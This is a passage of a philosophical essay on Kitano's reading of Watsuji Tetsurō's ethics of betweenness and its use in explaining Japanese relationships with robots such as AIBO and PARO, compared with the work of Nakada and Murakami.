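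People can also grow attached to a robot when it misbehaves. Gygi retells an incident that the anthropologist Kubo Akinori recorded at a meeting of AIBO owners, where one of the robot dogs pushed its head through a paper screen. The owner put this down to the dog's mischievous personality, where an engineer would have suspected a sensor fault. Gygi concludes that people see a person in a robot when it resists them, whereas Kitano expects the bond to show in good behaviour.

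None of this shows that people *should* relate to robots this way. Kitano writes approvingly of the Japanese attitude but doesn't argue that anyone else ought to adopt it. Kureha asks whether the attitude is desirable and finds little reason to praise it. It may not even protect the robots, since one study found that children abused a robot even though they thought of it as humanlike. An attached owner is also easy to exploit, because a manufacturer can claim that the robot has needs that cost money.

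Kureha is less worried that robots deceive people. Many users treat a robot as if it had a mind but deny that it has one when asked, so they are probably playing along. Children and people with dementia may be deceived, and he wants parents and carers to watch for this. In general, he would deal with such harms case by case.

His most serious warning is about who gets a place in society. In 2011, Nanto City gave the seal robot PARO an entry in a family register, with its Japanese developer as its father. Long-term foreign residents can't have their own register unless they become citizens. PARO got its place through a relationship with a Japanese man, much as Kitano's argument would allow, while people with far stronger claims were denied one.

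## How faithful is Kitano to Watsuji?

Kitano gives Watsuji one paragraph and a footnote, and bases her account of robots on them. The paragraph is accurate but limited. Watsuji held that ethics is the study of *ningen*, and Kitano divides the word as he did. She also reports that he defines human beings as individual and social at once, which is the central idea of his theory.

Kitano always writes "betweenness" and never uses Watsuji's term, *aidagara*. Yuasa Yasuo, a student of Watsuji's, explained it as the human relationships of everyday life, such as living in a certain town or working for a certain firm. The English word is much vaguer, which makes it easy to move from the betweenness of human beings to the betweenness of "human beings and robots" without noticing that the subject has changed.

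In her footnote, Kitano credits the philosopher Robert Carter, whose book *Encounter with Enlightenment* encouraged her theory that Japanese ethics is the study of the community. Carter traces Japanese moral thought to Shinto, Confucianism and Buddhism. Kitano takes her idea of spirits from Shinto and her idea of place from Confucianism. She mentions Buddhism only in this footnote and never mentions emptiness, the Buddhist idea that Watsuji's theory depends on.

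In the same footnote, Kitano says that Carter and Yamamoto Seisaku translated the whole of *Rinrigaku* into English in 1996, but they translated only the first volume, as Sevilla points out. She also dates the book to 1934 in the footnote and to 1937 in her reference list. These slips don't show that she misread Watsuji, because she lists the Japanese edition and could have worked from that. But she gives page numbers for Yoshida Mitsukuni and José Galván and none for Watsuji, so it is hard to tell which passages she had in mind.

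### The individual who never leaves

For Watsuji, people become individuals by breaking away from a group, and then become ethical by giving up that separateness. Kitano leaves out both steps. In her summary, the members of a group respect one another, and the system "embraces individual persons as determined social status", so an individual is someone who holds a social position.

Kitano changes the dual definition she has just reported. Watsuji's two sides are in tension because one is a person who can refuse what the group expects. Kitano replaces that person with a position in the group, so both of her sides are social.

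The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Watsuji, by Carter and Erin McCarthy, gives the example of a person who rebels against an inherited Shinto faith. For Watsuji, this rebellion is a necessary step towards becoming an individual. Kitano's account of Japan includes nobody like this, although her argument about robots relies on a belief in spirits that a Japanese person might well reject.

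Watsuji also had a more flexible view of social rules than Kitano does. In a passage that Mayeda quotes, he discusses people who choose to eat with their fingers when custom requires chopsticks. A guest who does this at a formal dinner insults the host, but someone who does it among friends is only having fun. The custom makes the act meaningful, but what it means depends on the relationship. Kitano writes that people who overstep their position face condemnation and feel shame, which fits the formal dinner but doesn't account for friends who break the custom for fun.

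Kitano also simplifies Watsuji by ranking harmony above the individual. Watsuji wrote in 1935 that communion between people "does not mean their becoming merely one", and that only unique individuals can cooperate. He also thought that conduct becomes unethical when the movement between individual and group stops. By that standard, people who keep to their place all their lives without questioning it fall short, though Kitano would call them virtuous.

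Kitano's main example shows how much the omission matters. By travelling to Iraq against his government's advice, Kōda Shōsei set himself apart, which is roughly Watsuji's first negation. The second would have required him to give up that separateness himself. His apology, made under threat of death, is poor evidence that he did, and public condemnation can't do it for him. Kitano nevertheless treats the apology and the condemnation as rinri in practice, and cites Watsuji as the authority on this kind of ethics.

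### Watsuji's own collectivism

Kitano could reply that Watsuji came to hold much the same view. He thought the second negation leads people beyond their particular groups towards an absolute whole, and that the state is the highest form this whole has taken so far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he praised the Japanese willingness to die for the Emperor. In *America's National Character* (1944), he contrasted this willingness with the selfishness he saw in the West. He took his ideal from *bushidō*, and Kitano's model is also the loyal samurai, so she agrees closely with Watsuji's views in 1944.

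Many scholars have found collectivism in Watsuji's text without any help from Kitano. Sevilla reviews their criticisms:

- The American sociologist Robert Bellah argued in 1965 that Watsuji deified the state and had a very weak sense of the individual as a critic.
- Sakai Naoki describes Watsuji's ethics as one of *nakayoshi*, or getting along, in which people never really form new relationships with strangers.
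- Yuasa thought that his teacher tended to put the whole first, and called the ethics a "gigantic failure" that fell with Japan's defeat.
- Other critics say that Watsuji gives absolute value to community and forgets that a community, such as a band of robbers, can itself be unethical.

The last objection is even more damaging to Kitano, because Kitano can only describe a robber who breaks with the band as failing to keep his place, while Watsuji can at least say that the robber has made the first negation.

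In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carter and McCarthy consider Watsuji's theory balanced and suggest that readers who find it collectivist may be thinking of how Japanese society often works in practice. They also point to the third volume of *Rinrigaku*, where Watsuji writes that no nation has found the one correct path or has the right to assimilate another culture.

Mayeda quotes a passage that helps the defence more, because it concerns individuals, not nations. In it, Watsuji writes that a whole that comes before individuals and determines them "does not really exist", and that it is wrong to insist that a social group exists independently. Someone who consistently believed this could not ask people to sacrifice themselves to the group as if it were greater than its members.

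But Watsuji was not consistent. His defenders Carter and McCarthy admit that, in trying to get away from egoism, he gave the state primacy over the rights of individuals and groups. They also say that he moved too easily from describing how Japanese people behave to recommending it. In their view, samurai may have been loyal to evil lords, but nobody ought to imitate that loyalty. Kitano follows Watsuji in this fault when she goes from what Japanese people expect of one another to what social virtue is.

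Sevilla came to the dispute from both sides. He had taught Watsuji in Manila, where most of the more than 200 students he surveyed chose Watsuji as their favourite ethical theorist. When he moved to Japan in 2011, he found that the scholars around him were almost unanimously critical and used words such as "totalitarian" and "collectivist". He went back to the three volumes of *Rinrigaku* and concluded that Watsuji had changed his position:

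- In 1937, Watsuji was ambiguous. In some passages the double negation is an endless cycle that balances the individual and the whole, and in others it is a three-stage process that favours the whole.
- In 1942, during the war, he largely submerged the individual in closed groups, and allowed for social change only as progress in culture.
- In 1949, he brought the individual back as the one who senses what society ought to become and guides it there. The double negation now aimed at a unity that preserves differences.

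This explains how Watsuji's admirers and critics can both quote him accurately. It also gives Kitano a partial defence, since her rinri is close to Watsuji's 1942 position. But she presents the three volumes as a single study of Japanese ethics and doesn't say that his view of the individual changed. Her reading is hardest to reconcile with the 1949 volume, in which individuals help to decide what their society should be. Even in 1942, Watsuji was developing a theory that he had first argued for with the double negation, and Kitano gives its conclusion without that argument.

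### An ethics for Japan or for everyone?

Kitano says that putting social harmony above the individual is peculiar to Japan, and that Watsuji's study of *ningen* makes Japanese ethics distinctive. The English translation encourages this reading, because Yamamoto and Carter added the subtitle *Ethics in Japan* to a book Watsuji called simply "Ethics".

Watsuji's main arguments are about human beings in general. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined a state of nature in which people lived as separate individuals before forming a society. Watsuji replied that everyone is born into relationships, beginning with a mother and other caregivers. This is as true in England as in Japan. Tosaka Jun's complaint that Watsuji made Japan the measure of all ethical theory makes sense only if Watsuji meant his theory to apply everywhere, not just to describe Japanese customs.

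Kitano's view still has some support. Yuasa considered Watsuji's system a failure, but thought it had expressed traditional Japanese ethics in opposition to modern ethical theory. Watsuji also wrote at length about Japanese culture and took many of his examples from it. He is probably best read as using Japanese words and customs as evidence for a general theory, and Kitano as mistaking that evidence for the theory itself.

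The contrast with the West has also weakened since Watsuji's day. Kōno Tetsuya, in an essay on Watsuji and the ethics of care, explains that Watsuji was reacting against a Western ethics that still tended to understand morality through the relation between humans and God. Kōno adds that Western philosophers now mostly treat ethics as a matter of society and, broadly, of human relationships. The idea that ethics concerns what happens between people is therefore no longer especially Japanese.

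Kitano wants to explain why robots fit into Japanese society more easily than into European society. Betweenness can't explain the difference if all human beings live in it, as Watsuji thought. It might if only Japanese people do, but then she can't cite Watsuji for that claim.

Kitano could have used Watsuji's idea of *fūdo*, or milieu, to avoid the problem, by saying that everyone lives in relationships but Japanese customs make people more aware of them. Carter and McCarthy similarly write that the social side of the self was more prominent in Japan than in the West, especially in Watsuji's time. But Kitano doesn't mention his book *Fūdo*, and *Rinrigaku* is the only work by Watsuji in her references.

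### Can a thing be a partner in betweenness?

Kitano departs furthest from Watsuji when she puts a robot on one side of the relationship. In *Rinrigaku*, betweenness is mutual. Watsuji writes, in a passage that Mayeda quotes, "My seeing Thou is already determined by your seeing me," and he says the same of love.

In the relationship Kitano describes, the owner feels close to the robot, but the robot feels nothing in return. Watsuji explicitly distinguished such one-way attention from betweenness.

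The robot also lacks two abilities that partners in a relationship need, on Watsuji's account. It can't break away from the household and then choose to come back, so it can't take part in the double negation. A robot that leaves the house because of a navigation fault hasn't rejected the family. It also can't betray anyone's trust in Watsuji's sense, which involves one person responding to another. An owner may say that she trusts her robot, but people also say this of a ladder when they mean that it's reliable.

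Watsuji did give things a role in human relationships. In his account, roads, postal routes, newspapers and broadcasts connect people, but none of them is a party to a relationship, however much it may matter to one.

In *A moral ground for technology*, Inutsuka (2019) develops this side of Watsuji. On Inutsuka's reading, people understand their tools best when they see them as expressions of *aidagara*, and good consists in responding to trust and evil in betraying it. If a woman buys her elderly father a robot so that he can go on living alone, the robot expresses their relationship. If she promises to have it repaired but forgets, and he then falls, she, not the robot, has betrayed his trust. On this reading, Watsuji's ethics gives a robot moral importance without requiring it to have a spirit, but doesn't give it the partnership with its owner that Kitano wants.

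One passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kitano more support. Carter and McCarthy write that, for Watsuji, a person's ethical identity reaches "beyond merely human relations" and includes the surrounding world as part of *fūdo*. They also count the technology a community needs to survive as part of its climate. A robot could clearly belong to *fūdo* in this sense.

But something can belong to *fūdo* without being a partner in a relationship. People discover their connection with one another when they feel the cold together, but the cold isn't a partner in that relationship. The passage supports the claim that how we live with things is part of who we are, and therefore that someone who smashes robots for fun may have a flaw in his character, but not the claim that a robot should respect its owner.

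In Watsuji's essays on the medieval Zen master Dōgen, published together in 1926, emptiness characterises everything that exists, including mountains, rivers and stars. Mayeda shows that in the later *Rinrigaku* Watsuji uses it specifically to explain human existence. The earlier view, in which people and things share the same nature, would have helped Kitano only a little. She needs a robot that gains its identity from its owner, but under this view a robot would be empty in the same way as a mountain, whether or not anyone owned it.

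### Nakada and Murakami

Two other Japanese scholars have used similar ideas to try to find a place for robots. One of them, Nakada (2012), starts from *ba*, a place where things, events and people meet, in *Autonomous Robots and Ba*. He draws on the philosopher Nishida Kitarō, the psychiatrist Kimura Bin and Heidegger, but doesn't cite Watsuji. He cites Kitano only for her observation that Japanese robot researchers have taken little interest in ethics.

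Nakada argues that people who ask whether a robot is autonomous often confuse several kinds of place. He distinguishes five:

1. In the physical place where a robot moves, it can look autonomous because nobody is steering it.
2. In the place of purposes, it is dependent, because human beings decide what it is for.
3. In its physical surroundings, it is both. Some robots walk steadily because a rhythm emerges from the interaction of their bodies with the environment.
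4. In the place of bodily movement, robots and people have something in common. Nerve circuits that generate rhythms help animals to walk, and probably people too, and engineers have built similar mechanisms into robots.
5. In the place of self-reflection, researchers examine the assumptions that they themselves bring to the question.

Kitano's betweenness contains an owner and a robot. Through the second kind of place, Nakada also considers the people who design and sell the robot. He warns that a company's intentions may enter people's minds unnoticed through pet robots such as AIBO. An owner may think the robot is responding to her when she is reacting to choices the manufacturer made.

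Nakada also offers a possible basis for Kitano's claim that a tool shares its owner's identity. In the rubber hand illusion, people feel that a fake hand belongs to their own body even though they know it is fake. Research on tool use likewise suggests that the brain's representation of the body can extend to include a tool. This explanation doesn't require a belief in spirits, but it fits a handheld tool much better than a robot that moves around the house by itself. It also gives no reason why the tool should behave ethically.

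In his 2019 chapter, Nakada does include Watsuji, along with Nishida, Yuasa and the philosopher Ichikawa Hiroshi. He finds in Japanese thought a "oneness" in which people and things are not yet separate, and uses it to understand the minds and bodies of robots. This matches part of Watsuji's account, which describes the second negation as a merging of self and others. But Watsuji thought people must first become separate, and Nakada's "oneness" leaves out that step, as Kitano does. It also includes things, whereas *Rinrigaku* describes a unity between people.

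Nakada's *ba* at least isn't limited to Japan. *Robots and Privacy in Japanese, Thai and Chinese Cultures* applies the idea to survey data from three countries and concludes that attitudes to robots make sense only in light of people's wider views about a good and virtuous life. This approach is closer to Watsuji's general theory than Kitano's claim that rinri is peculiar to Japan.

Murakami comes closer to Watsuji's vocabulary than either of them. He says that robots pose a problem for the rinri of *aidagara*, because people now interact with machines that "appear to be human but are not". He proposes a new kind of place, the *Kijin Ba*, where humans and such machines can interact. He also says that nobody has yet done research on rinri that takes account of culture and social context, which is unfair to Kitano, who had attempted such research almost twenty years earlier.

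Murakami starts from a point that Kitano passes over, which is that the existing ethics of relationships wasn't made for robots. Kitano fits the robot into a relationship through its owner. Murakami's approach is more faithful to Watsuji, who had only human partners in mind. Murakami also addresses the social responsibility that comes with technology, which Kitano hardly touches. But as he summarises it, his proposal doesn't include the individual's break from the group, so it doesn't restore the missing half of Watsuji's theory.

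Murakami (2025), in *A "Chu Rin" of a <Kousou Ba>*, extends the approach from robots to AI-generated figures that people may meet in virtual reality or as holograms. He calls such a figure an "information-oriented legal entity" and asks what norms might form when people socialise with it. Kitano's account would be hard to apply here, because a hologram that thousands of people meet at once has no single owner whose identity it could share.
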